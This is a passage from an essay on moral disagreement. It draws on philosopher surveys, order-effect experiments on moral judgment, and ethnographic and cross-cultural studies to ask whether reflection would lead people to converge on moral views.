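Whether that undermines the agreement depends on why so many philosophers are atheists. If theists oppose abortion because they believe that God gives every embryo a soul, their dispute with atheists is partly about whether God exists, which is not itself a moral question. The side that is right about God then has better grounds for its view of abortion. So if good arguments made philosophers atheists, those arguments also give some support to their views on abortion. But if they were atheists before they heard the arguments, their agreement reflects the kind of people who go into philosophy.

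Capital punishment, by contrast, doesn't appear in the published list of the strongest correlations between philosophers' answers, which goes down to 0.35, so neither theism nor support for capitalism seems to predict views on it well. Being American is modestly correlated (0.18) with thinking capital punishment permissible, which implies that roughly a quarter of American philosophers who take a side think so, compared with about an eighth of the others.

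American philosophers are still far from the American public on the death penalty. Rose Institute's *How Many Americans Support the Death Penalty?* (2021) describes two online surveys of about 5,000 registered voters, in which 76% (2019) and 72% (2020) supported the death penalty for at least some types of murder. Most pollsters ask a more general question and find 55–60% in favour. Philosophers answered a slightly different question, about whether the death penalty is permissible. Someone can think that executing a murderer is permissible and still oppose the death penalty as a policy, so permissibility ought to be easier to accept, which makes the gap more striking.

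Poll results also depend on how the poll is carried out. The Pew Research Center found that support for the death penalty was about 8 points higher online than by phone among college graduates, and about 11 points higher among other people. The PhilPapers survey was also online, so this can't account for the gap.

Philosophers may have rejected the death penalty because they examined the arguments for it and found them weak, but they may also have come from the part of the population that already opposed it. The weak link with religion is evidence against selection by religion, but three quarters of philosophers are on the left, so selection by politics remains possible. A survey of people who are already philosophers can't show what they thought before they entered the field.

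### How much are correlated opinions worth?

A standard statistical result gives some idea of how much shared influences reduce the value of agreement. Suppose that *n* people estimate the same quantity, that each person's error has the same variance *σ²*, and that the errors of any two people have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is then *σ²*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent estimates has variance *σ²*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that would be just as informative:

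*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If *n* = 1,000 and *r* = 0.1, *m* is about 10. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the value of *r* for moral philosophers.

| People asked | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

*m* can never exceed 1/*r*, no matter how many people we ask. Asking more people averages out their individual mistakes but not the ones they share. At *r* = 0.1, going from 100 philosophers to 1,000 adds less than one independent opinion.

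This makes a big difference to what a majority can show. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and 80% of them say yes. If 1,000 people answered independently, yes would be practically certain to be right. If only ten did, and eight said yes, someone who started out undecided should put the odds at about 11 to 1 in favor of yes. That is still good evidence, but a few strong arguments on the other side could outweigh it.

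We can't calculate *r* from the survey, because *r* in the formula is the correlation between people's *errors*, and measuring that requires knowing the right answers. People who agree because they have all seen the truth don't share an error. The correlation of −0.65 between theism and accepting abortion isn't *r* either, because it relates answers to two different questions.

Philosophers' answers to different questions are also correlated, so agreement on ten questions may not be ten independent cases of agreement. *What do philosophers believe?* statistically analyzed the 2009 answers and suggested that a few underlying components predict much of the variation in philosophers' views. Two philosophers who agree about God may therefore also agree about the mind and abortion. But these connections are fairly loose, since in 2020 the two most important components together accounted for about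 21% of the variation.

### Disagreement among similar people

Agreement is less impressive among people with similar backgrounds, but their disagreement is harder to explain away. Upbringing is a natural explanation when a Catholic bishop and a secular socialist disagree about abortion. It is a less plausible one when a consequentialist and a deontologist disagree, if both are secular, left-leaning philosophers with American doctorates. Philosophers are almost evenly split on ethical theory and badly divided over eating meat, even though they are so alike in other ways.

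The background differences that the survey did record explain little of this. American philosophers are slightly less likely to be consequentialists (a correlation of −0.13), and women are slightly less likely to think it permissible to eat both meat and animal products (−0.16). Even the strongest of these links, between youth and veganism, accounts for only about 7% of the variation. Theism strongly predicts views on abortion but is not strongly correlated with any of the three ethical theories.

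Upbringing, temperament or a persuasive teacher could still explain some of the disagreement, and Bourget and Chalmers didn't ask about those. Two people can also have the same politics for different reasons. But if philosophy does discourage people with unusual views, some of the agreement among philosophers may come from selection, and a survey of them will tend to understate how much equally capable people would disagree. The disagreement the survey did find would then be stronger evidence against the idea that reflection produces convergence.

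### Does philosophy reward disagreement?

Professional training can also create disagreement. A philosopher can't build a career by defending existing views with existing arguments. She needs a new position or objection, and her teachers will have trained her to find one. People who enjoy arguing against the majority may also be more likely to go into philosophy. If so, some of the disagreement among philosophers comes from how the profession works, and people who reflected without these incentives might agree more.

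The need for novelty is a plausible cause of disputes between specialists, but the survey gives this explanation only limited support. Respondents were anonymous unless they chose otherwise, so they had little to gain by claiming an unusual view. Specialists in normative ethics also agree slightly more than other philosophers about the trolley cases. If the need for novelty were the main cause of disagreement, they should be more divided, since their careers depend on saying something new about ethics.

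Mathematicians, like philosophers, need new results to get published, and this doesn't stop them from agreeing about the old ones. In ethics, where no proof can settle a dispute, the search for novelty can prolong it. This search is less likely to explain why philosophers are so divided about eating meat, because the main positions are old and most of the people who answered that question don't work on ethics.

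## Experiments on expertise, reflection and argument

Disagreement among philosophers is a good guide to what study leaves unresolved only if study makes people better at moral judgment. Experimenters can't check philosophers' moral judgments against known correct answers, but they can test whether irrelevant factors change them, such as the order in which people read the cases. A change caused only by that order is called an *order effect*, and the 2020 PhilPapers survey found one in philosophers' answers about the switch case. A person whose answer depends on the order either must sometimes be wrong or has no settled view.

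### Order effects among philosophers

For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave moral cases in varying order to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and non-academics. Some were trolley cases, and others were about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and an equally reckless one who hits a girl. A third kind compared doing harm with failing to help, for example snatching a life vest from a drowning person and not offering one.

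The order of the cases affected all three groups about equally. The table shows how many people gave the switch and footbridge cases the same rating on a seven-point scale.

| Group | Switch case first | Footbridge case first |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% |
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |

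People's opinions about the switch case are easier to change than their opinions about pushing a man off a bridge. As in the PhilPapers survey, people who have just condemned pushing tend to condemn the switch too, apparently to be consistent. Those who read the switch case first tend to accept it but don't go on to accept pushing. So people's conclusions can depend on which case they read first. This is a problem for the hope that reflection would lead people to agree, because any long course of reflection also has a starting point, which could affect its conclusions.

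Order seemed to affect philosophers' principles too. The *doctrine of double effect* holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. Many philosophers use it to explain why one may turn the trolley but not push the man. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen the switch case first, compared with 46% if they had seen the footbridge case first. When the order of the moral luck cases pushed in the same direction as the order of the trolley cases, the gap grew to 70% against 28%. Among ethics specialists with PhDs, it was 62% against 29%. Schwitzgebel concludes that some philosophers choose principles afterwards to justify verdicts they reached for other reasons.

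The philosopher Michael Otsuka has suggested that something similar may have happened to the whole profession. Most moral philosophers think it permissible to turn the trolley even in "loop" cases, where the side track rejoins the main one and only the body of the person on it stops the trolley. They usually meet these cases just after the ordinary switch case. Otsuka showed his students the footbridge case and a loop case before the switch case, and in an informal show of hands, most of those willing to answer thought it wrong to kill the one person in either. In a preliminary look at published papers on trolley cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong link between the order in which an author presents the cases and the author's conclusions. But if Otsuka is right, philosophers agree about loop cases because of the order in which they happened to meet them.

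### Do specialisation and reflection help?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tried to eliminate the order effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, almost all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They excluded departments they had contacted for the earlier study.

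Everyone rated two cases in random order, one of which was the switch case. Half of the participants also rated pushing a man into the trolley's path, and the rest rated pulling a lever that drops him there through a trapdoor. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Half of the participants were also instructed to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and thinking about how they would respond to variants of the case, and they had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

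| Case | Average rating if first | Average rating if second | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop him through a trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Turn the switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

Philosophers showed about the same order effects as non-philosophers. The sample was large enough that even a small difference between the groups would probably have shown up. Asking people to reflect didn't reduce the effects either, although those who were asked took about twice as long to answer. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, called themselves experts on it, or said they had a stable opinion about it.

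Specialists in ethics seemed, if anything, more affected by the order of the cases than other philosophers. When the switch case came first, 26% of specialists gave both cases the same rating, and when it came second, 56% did. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. There were only about 100 specialists, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The result is therefore not good evidence that studying ethics makes people's judgments less stable, but it does make a large benefit unlikely.

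Participants also answered a problem made famous by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One program will certainly save 200, while the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. The same options can also be described by how many people will die. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the first problem they saw was worded in terms of deaths, compared with 32% when it was worded in terms of people saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

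Wording can therefore create disagreement between people who don't differ in their values. For example, two philosophers picked at random would make the same choice about 62% of the time if they read the same wording, but only 40% if they read different wordings.

The findings about principles did not replicate as well. The earlier order effect was absent in the 2015 study, where 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the switch case first and 62% after seeing it second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had made several changes to the experiment, including adding the reflection condition, and too few participants took the version closest to the original for a proper comparison. Philosophers' principles may well be more stable than the 2012 figures suggest.

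### Objections to the order-effect studies

A person might learn something from one case that is relevant to the next. Someone who has just thought about the man on the bridge may notice for the first time that turning the switch also kills somebody, and reasonably judge turning it more harshly. This is a good explanation for people who are new to the cases, but it is much less plausible for philosophers, 77% of whom already knew both the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect.

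Another objection is that a philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for twenty years should remember what she thinks about it. If her answer depends on the order of the questions, perhaps she never had a firm view, and her instability does not count against philosophers who do. To test this, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers whether they had a stable opinion, and the 40% who said they did were just as susceptible as the rest. But some of them may have said so because they did not like to admit that their professional opinions were unstable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also doubt that order would sway Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known papers on the problem.

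An average effect also doesn't show that everyone is unstable. The share of people who rated the switch case the same as pushing was 24% when they saw the switch case first and 45% when they saw it second. That could happen if the order changed the answers of about a fifth of people and made no difference to the rest.

Order effects also don't explain most of the disagreement about these cases. In the 2015 study, order accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in ratings of the switch case, where its effect was largest, and less than a hundredth in ratings of pushing. Mood, wording and other accidents probably add more noise, but nobody knows how much.

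### A more mixed picture

Philosophers might resist some biases but not others. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested laypeople and expert moral philosophers for five biases in a large online experiment. In one case, a man on a pier can make a noise that diverts a shark away from five swimmers and toward a fisherman. Some participants judged whether he should make a noise that will result in the five being saved, and others judged whether he should make a noise that will result in the fisherman being killed.

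Across the five cases combined, the wording influenced both philosophers and laypeople. The effect was slightly larger for laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Horvath and Wiegmann looked at each case separately, only the disease problem produced a clearly significant effect among philosophers, while laypeople were also susceptible to the wording of the shark case. Wiegmann accepts that this apparent advantage for the philosophers would not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests he and Horvath ran.

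One of the five biases probably doesn't exist. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found that both philosophers and other people judge an act differently depending on whether they imagine doing it themselves or watching someone else do it, although the effect went in opposite directions in the two groups. Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in either group. By contrast, *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* reports that people rate pushing the man more favourably if the dilemma also includes some irrelevant options, and that expert moral philosophers are no less susceptible to this than laypeople.

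Horvath and Wiegmann think their results allow a piecemeal defence of philosophers' expertise, in which experiments show that philosophers resist a particular influence in a particular kind of case. This wouldn't help philosophers much in practice, since they can't tell without such experiments which of their judgments are free of these influences.

### If philosophers are not expert judges

Philosophers know more about moral philosophy than other people do, but whether they are also better at judging particular cases is disputed. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, distinguishes two versions of the claim that they are. On the "master" model, philosophers' judgments about cases are generally far better than laypeople's, as a grandmaster's judgments about chess positions are. On the "immunity" model, philosophers are merely less prone to bias. He thinks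 the evidence supports neither model, and calls this kind of expertise largely a myth.

Training might fail to improve moral judgment because it lacks feedback. A chess player who misjudges a position loses the game, and a forecaster can compare her predictions with what happened. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, point out that people can't get accurate feedback on their moral judgments, and that a high level of expertise is unlikely to develop without it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training based on feedback might reduce bias better than teaching people logic or asking them to think harder. Such training would be hard to apply to ethics, because nobody knows how to score the answers.

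These results weaken an argument against convergence. If philosophers judge cases no better than anyone else, their disagreement about the footbridge case doesn't show that experts would disagree about it. Philosophers may lack the skill needed to resolve the case, and people who had that skill might agree.

But the results also remove a reason to expect convergence. Philosophers were the best available example of people whose training should have made them more reliable, and on these tests it made little or no difference. An optimist now has to hope for a kind of moral training that nobody has yet shown to work. The PhilPapers survey found slightly more agreement about trolley cases among specialists in normative ethics, but this doesn't help the optimist much, since the order-effect studies give no sign that steadier judgments explain it.

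Philosophers could still be experts at evaluating arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophy graduate students were much better than several comparison groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. If ethical theories should be judged mainly by arguments, philosophers' disagreement about them retains much of its strength as evidence against convergence. Horvath defends the view that philosophers argue for their verdicts about cases rather than just reporting how the cases strike them. On that view, experiments on quick judgments have little bearing on how philosophers work.

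Philosophical expertise seems to lie partly in work that questionnaires can't measure, such as writing a book on the trolley problem. But some premises of ethical arguments are verdicts about cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told some participants to consider arguments on both sides, and the order of the cases affected their verdicts as much as everyone else's. However, a minute or so of private thought is a poor test of the effect of serious argument.

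### What reflection does to people's views

Reflection can change people's average view without bringing their views closer together. Suppose that 20% of people approve of pushing the man, and that after reflecting 40% do. The chance that two people picked at random agree has fallen from 68% to 52%. Views converge only if their spread narrows, but experiments on reflection often report just the average.

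Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, tested whether thinking more carefully makes people more utilitarian, meaning more willing to do harm for a better overall result. Some participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of maths problems with tempting wrong answers, before answering moral dilemmas. For instance, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, but 10 comes to mind first. Taking the test first made people's answers to the dilemmas more utilitarian.

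If reflection reliably pushed everyone toward one theory, that would be some evidence for eventual convergence on it. But FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two attempts to replicate the result, published in 2018 and 2023, and both failed. In the later one, participants who saw the maths problems first gave no stronger utilitarian responses than the others. Even the original result was only a shift in the average, and if most people start out rejecting the utilitarian answer, a modest shift toward it leaves them more divided.

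Other experiments suggest the opposite. In the 2015 study of philosophers and other academics, participants told to reflect judged pushing the man and dropping him through the trapdoor slightly more harshly, while their ratings of the switch case hardly changed. Similarly, Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences. So it is not clear which way reflection moves people on average, and the direction may depend on how experimenters prompt it.

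In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, 54% of participants gave the two trolley cases the same rating when they weren't instructed to reflect, compared with 39% when they were. The instructions clearly shifted participants toward treating the cases differently, but left them almost exactly as divided. Calculated roughly from these figures, the chance that two participants would agree about whether the cases are equivalent rose only from 50% to 52%.

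These participants reflected for very little time. Those given the instructions typically spent 98 seconds on the first trolley case and 66 seconds on the second, compared with 49 and 34 seconds for the others. Both groups answered an online questionnaire, so no opponent could point out a weakness in their view or offer an argument they hadn't thought of. The effect of an extra minute alone with a trolley case is weak evidence about where idealised reflection would lead, whether or not that minute brings people's views closer together.

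The ethics specialists are a better guide to the effects of long reflection, because many have thought about such questions for years and argued about them with colleagues. Their judgments still depended on the order of the cases. But the 2015 study included only about a hundred of them, and they had chosen their own speciality.

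## Field studies of moral codes in different societies

Most of the evidence so far comes from educated people in a few rich countries. If people's moral views depend heavily on the customs they grew up with, this evidence will understate how much humanity disagrees. Ethnographers, who live in a society and describe its way of life in detail, have recorded moral codes in hundreds of societies, including small groups of hunter-gatherers and herders.

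An ethnographer can hear people praise and blame each other unprompted and see whether they follow the rules they state, which a questionnaire would miss. But she also has to decide what they believe about the facts, because a shocking custom can come from familiar values and an unfamiliar belief. Suppose people in some society kill their parents before their parents grow frail. If they believe that everyone spends the afterlife in the body they died with, they may be acting out of the same love that leads other people to nurse their parents. The ethnographer must also decide which of a society's rules are moral. A rule against eating a certain animal might be, or it might be more like table manners or a warning about bad luck.

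Few ethnographers have made these decisions with philosophers' questions in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers seldom cite ethnographers' work partly because most field studies did not examine whether a disagreement was fundamental. The philosopher Richard Brandt did his own fieldwork to investigate this question.

### Brandt and the Hopi

In 1954, Brandt published a study of the ethics of the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona. He learned that Hopi children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. Adults did not object, although many white Americans would have called the play cruel.

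Brandt looked for a factual belief that could explain the difference. If the Hopi thought birds felt no pain, or that animals who suffered were rewarded after death, they and the white Americans might have had the same values. He found no such belief. The Hopi knew that animals could suffer, and if anything they saw animals as closer to human beings than white Americans did. He concluded that the two groups probably had different basic attitudes to causing animals pain.

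This is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on which beliefs Brandt thought to check. The Hopi might have held a belief he never asked about, such as one about what rough play teaches a child. Some of them found his questions hard and were amazed at the suggestion that ethical questions might have no right answer. People who have never had to defend a custom may not be able to state the beliefs behind it.

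The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams made a more radical objection in 1997, arguing that nobody can describe such a case fully enough to show that the disagreement is fundamental. Brandt would have to show that the Hopi and the white Americans were judging the same act, understood in the same way. But what an act means to people depends on many of their other beliefs and practices, and an outsider can never be sure of having found all the relevant ones. White Americans also tolerated much animal suffering, for instance in hunting for sport. Perhaps both groups thought that some purposes excuse hurting animals, and disagreed about which.

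A field study can provide evidence that a disagreement is fundamental, although Moody-Adams is right that it can't prove it. Each plausible factual explanation that fails makes a difference in values more likely, just as a doctor can become confident in a diagnosis without excluding every possible disease. Her objection also applies to the opposite conclusion, because showing that the disagreement was not fundamental would require the same full description of the case that, on her view, Brandt could not give.

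### Honour in the American South

The best-known recent candidate for a fundamental disagreement comes from the United States. In 1996 the social psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued that certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the South than in the North because the South has a *culture of honour*, which permits a harsh response even to a minor insult. Many early settlers in the South were descended from herders in places such as Scotland. A herder with a reputation for violent retaliation was less likely to have his cattle stolen, and Nisbett and Cohen think the attitude persisted after the herding ended.

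In 2008 the philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias used this work to argue against moral realism. A northerner and a southerner can agree about what one man said to another and how badly a punch would hurt him, and still disagree about whether he deserved one. Their disagreement doesn't seem to require either of them to be ignorant of a non-moral fact or to make any other obvious mistake. Doris and Plakias therefore tentatively conclude that it might well persist under ideal conditions.

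People often do what they think is wrong, so a higher rate of violence doesn't by itself show a moral disagreement. The argument therefore depends on Nisbett and Cohen being right that southerners are more likely to *approve* of violence in defence of honour. It also depends on why they approve. If they do so because they think it prevents worse violence later, they disagree with northerners about a matter of fact. The history of herding can't settle why they approve, because people may now value the norm for its own sake even if it began as a way to protect cattle.

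The main reply is that moral thinking can have defects other than ignorance and bias, and the philosopher David Brink counts a lack of systematic reflection as one. A southerner who thinks that an insult deserves a blow may never have asked whether this fits his other beliefs, and a northerner who disagrees may never have examined his own view. Nisbett and Cohen's evidence is about what people think now, so it can't show that the difference would survive if both of them made their views coherent. This is a fair criticism of the inference, but coherence alone would not make them agree, since a person can coherently believe that honour is worth fighting for.

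*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) treats honour norms as rules for competing over prestige, rather than as a way to deter attackers. This makes honour cultures differ from liberal ones more deeply than Nisbett and Cohen thought, which in some ways helps Doris and Plakias. But the paper also argues that the principles of honour are morally plausible in certain contexts, and that this supports pluralism rather than antirealism. A pluralist can say that honour and restraint are both really valuable. This may defend realism, but it gives less support to convergence, because people who recognise both values can still disagree about which matters more when someone insults them.

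### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

Both of these cases were chosen because people disagreed. To find out how typical they are, researchers need to look at many societies chosen for other reasons. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched ethnographies of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. They did this to test *morality-as-cooperation*, a theory which holds that morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of living and working together. The theory predicts that people everywhere will think these seven behaviours good.

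The 60 societies are a stratified random sample from a large archive of ethnographies, drawn from six world regions. For each society, the archive has at least 1,200 pages of material, and at least one trained ethnographer with a working knowledge of the language had lived there for more than a year. Curry and Mullins read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and recorded whether each described any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that Curry and Mullins had marked as relevant, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed. They ended up with 962 moral judgments.

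| Behaviour | Judged good | Judged bad | Societies where judged good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 218 | 1 | 90% |
| Helping family | 214 | 0 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 73% |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 0 | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 58% |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 15% |

The one exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed that he was not afraid of others. Seven other paragraphs reported that the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

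The low figures in the last column mostly reflect gaps in the records. The ethnographers had not set out to answer these questions, and Curry and colleagues found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs to read. Fairness was defined especially narrowly, so the coders counted dividing something to prevent or settle a dispute but not sharing in general, which is often praised in the ethnographies.

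This is strong evidence against the more extreme claims about moral diversity. John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every moral principle is rejected by some society, but Curry and colleagues looked for societies that rejected any of these seven and found none. But ethnographies describe what is normal in a society, so they can miss individuals who disagree. In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom mentions utilitarian friends who think family ties have no special moral weight. Curry and colleagues reply that such people are outliers.

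The categories were also broad enough to hide a lot of disagreement. Reciprocity included both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises, so a society that demanded revenge and one that preferred forgiveness could get the same score. A society could count as respecting property if it condemned theft only within the group. Curry and colleagues add that societies seemed to vary considerably in who could own what, and that in some of them people could own each other. A slave-owning society and one that abhorred slavery could therefore both count as respecting property.

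Five years later, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the analysis to all 256 societies in the archive by counting words with a computer. They listed words and phrases associated with upholding or violating each of the seven values, added suggestions from colleagues and related words from a database, and removed terms that produced false matches. For example, they could not use "own" as a sign of property, because it also appears in phrases like "her own family". They again found most of the values in most societies and in every region, with minor variations by region and by how people got their food. The results for the original 60 societies matched the hand coding well enough that they considered the method valid.

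The larger study makes it less likely that the first result was due to an unusual sample. But the two studies share a theory, an archive and an author, so they are not fully independent. Counting words in a text also reveals less about a society than reading the text does. A text may mention loyalty often because the people it describes value it highly, or because the ethnographer was interested in it.

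### Shared values and different priorities

Almost everyone thinks loyalty to family is good and theft is bad, but these values conflict when a man discovers that his father has stolen a sheep. According to Confucius, a son should not report his father to the authorities. Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict. The philosopher David Wong gives this example in another comment on the 60-society study. Both thinkers belonged to the same tradition and would have counted as supporters of family loyalty.

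Seven values can conflict in 21 pairs and be ranked in 5,040 orders, so two societies could endorse all seven and still give opposite answers whenever two of them conflicted. This is only an illustration, since real people don't apply a fixed ranking to every case, but it shows that a list of shared values determines little about how a society resolves conflicts between them.

Curry and colleagues say they could not measure how strongly people held each value or how they resolved conflicts. Their impression was that priorities varied. Family seemed to come before the group in some societies and after it in others. The duty to take revenge seemed overwhelming in some but gave way to group solidarity in others. The theory predicts such variation, because societies face different problems of cooperation. People who depend on their relatives for protection have more reason to put family first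 than people who can call the police.

If that is the whole explanation, some of these disagreements may be derivative or only apparent, because each society would be applying the same standard to its own circumstances. Wong doubts that the idea of cooperation is precise enough to show which priorities suit which conditions. The reason a society came to have a value can also differ from its members' reasons for holding it. Someone who thinks a son should protect his father *because he is his father* may not change their mind on learning that reporting thieves would help the village cooperate.

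People can also disagree about what a shared value requires. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, who also commented on the study, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other to earn money. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other favored an equal split as fairer. Both at least claimed to care about fairness. Their disagreement looks like the result of self-interest, which reflection might correct, but philosophers with nothing at stake also disagree about whether fairness means equal shares.

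### How much intentions matter

Comparing how people in different societies judge the same act is a more direct test than looking for values they all praise. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) made this comparison in ten societies on six continents to find out whether people everywhere judge deliberate wrongs more harshly than accidental ones. Eight of the societies were small-scale groups of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural Western community.

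The researchers told 322 people short stories about someone who hit another person, poisoned a village well, took someone's bag or broke a food taboo. The person acted deliberately in some versions and by accident in others, for example by mistaking the bag for their own. Other versions did not state the intention but gave the person a motive either to do the act or to avoid it. Listeners then rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and what it would do to the person's reputation.

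Overall, the odds of a rating one step harsher on the five-point scale were about five times as high when the person had acted deliberately or had a motive. But the effect varied a lot between societies. It was largest in the two Western ones, and there was no significant overall effect among the Himba of southern Africa or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Across all ten societies, intent multiplied the odds by about 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning the well, but only by about 1.5 for the food taboo.

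With about 32 people per society, the study could have missed a modest effect among the Himba or the Yasawans. What the Yasawans meant by their answers is also unclear. The anthropologist Dan Sperber points out in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* that they rated every act, including poisoning a well, about equally mildly. They may have thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. The theft in the story took place between strangers, but nearly all Yasawans know each other, and they find it more acceptable to steal from tourist resorts than from other villagers. Sperber also doubts that words like "bad person" and "punish" mean the same thing in every society.

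In reply, Clark Barrett accepted that differences in interpretation might explain some or even all of the variation. He defended the study as a trade-off because researchers who compare many societies can't investigate each answer in depth. That is a good reason to collect the data, but it leaves open whether people in these societies disagree about intentions or understood the stories differently.

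Even a real difference in moral judgment might stem from a disagreement about non-moral facts. Parts of the Pacific, including Yasawa, have norms against speculating about other people's reasons. If Yasawans ignore intentions because they think nobody can know them, their disagreement with people in Los Angeles is partly about how well people can judge what others intend. This explanation is less convincing for the stories that told listeners the act was an accident, although people used to disregarding claims about intentions may have disregarded these too.

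Longer fieldwork can help to separate these possibilities. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, examined how people in Madagascar respond to incest. They found that people there understand the role of intention well, both in incest and in other wrongs. When responding to incest, people consider both whether the couple were to blame and what incest would mean for society as a whole. Intentions can seem irrelevant because people expect disaster to follow even if the couple did not know that they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. If a researcher had asked them only how bad the act was, their answers would have mixed the two questions, and they might have appeared to think that innocent mistakes deserve as much blame as deliberate wrongs.

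## Moral dilemmas put to people in many countries

Ethnographers rarely count how many members of a society disagree with its rules. Researchers who want to measure moral disagreement write a few short dilemmas, translate them, present them to people in several countries and compare the answers.

To check a translation, researchers usually have someone translate it back into the original language and compare the two versions. This catches mistakes in wording, but people who understand the same sentence can still picture different acts. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, give an example from earlier research in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar, where widows may not eat fish. Americans saw this rule as an arbitrary convention, but people in Bhubaneswar believed that fish increases a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who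 ate it would act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Both groups might still agree that it is wrong to insult one's husband.

The people who answer these dilemmas are often students or internet users, who may be more like their counterparts in other countries than like their own neighbours. The dilemmas can also be so artificial that it's unclear how relevant the answers are to the moral decisions people actually face.

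### Harmless but offensive acts in Brazil and the United States

Haidt and colleagues avoided the problem with the fish by writing stories about acts that would offend people in both Brazil and the United States but hurt nobody. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it. In the other two stories, a brother and sister kiss passionately in secret, and a son breaks a deathbed promise to visit his mother's grave.

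Interviewers put the stories to 180 adults and 180 children in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife in the poor northeast and Porto Alegre in the richer south. The children didn't hear the story about the chicken. In each city, half the people had high socioeconomic status and half had low. Interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt, whether the person should be stopped or punished, and whether it would be all right for the act to be common in one country and unknown in another. People who said no to the last question were treating the act as wrong everywhere, not just as a breach of local custom.

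| Adults' average over the five stories | Recife | Porto Alegre | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or punish, low status | 63% | 57% | 63% |
| Stop or punish, high status | 35% | 34% | 19% |
| Wrong everywhere, low status | 70% | 64% | 63% |
| Wrong everywhere, high status | 26% | 29% | 14% |

Among adults, class mattered much more than city. The average gap between the classes was 32 points on whether an act should be punished and 43 points on whether it was wrong everywhere, while the largest gaps between cities were about 8 and 10 points. Haidt later summarised the study as showing much more variation between classes than between the two countries.

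This summary fits the children's answers less well. The gap between Recife and Philadelphia was about 40 points on both questions, compared with class gaps of 21 and 29 points. In Recife, even the high-status children wanted to stop or punish the person in 85% of cases.

The high-status adults were all university students, which may explain why they gave similar answers in all three cities. As with philosophers, they could agree because of who goes to university rather than what they learn there. Haidt and colleagues warn that studies of students will make the world look more morally uniform than it is.

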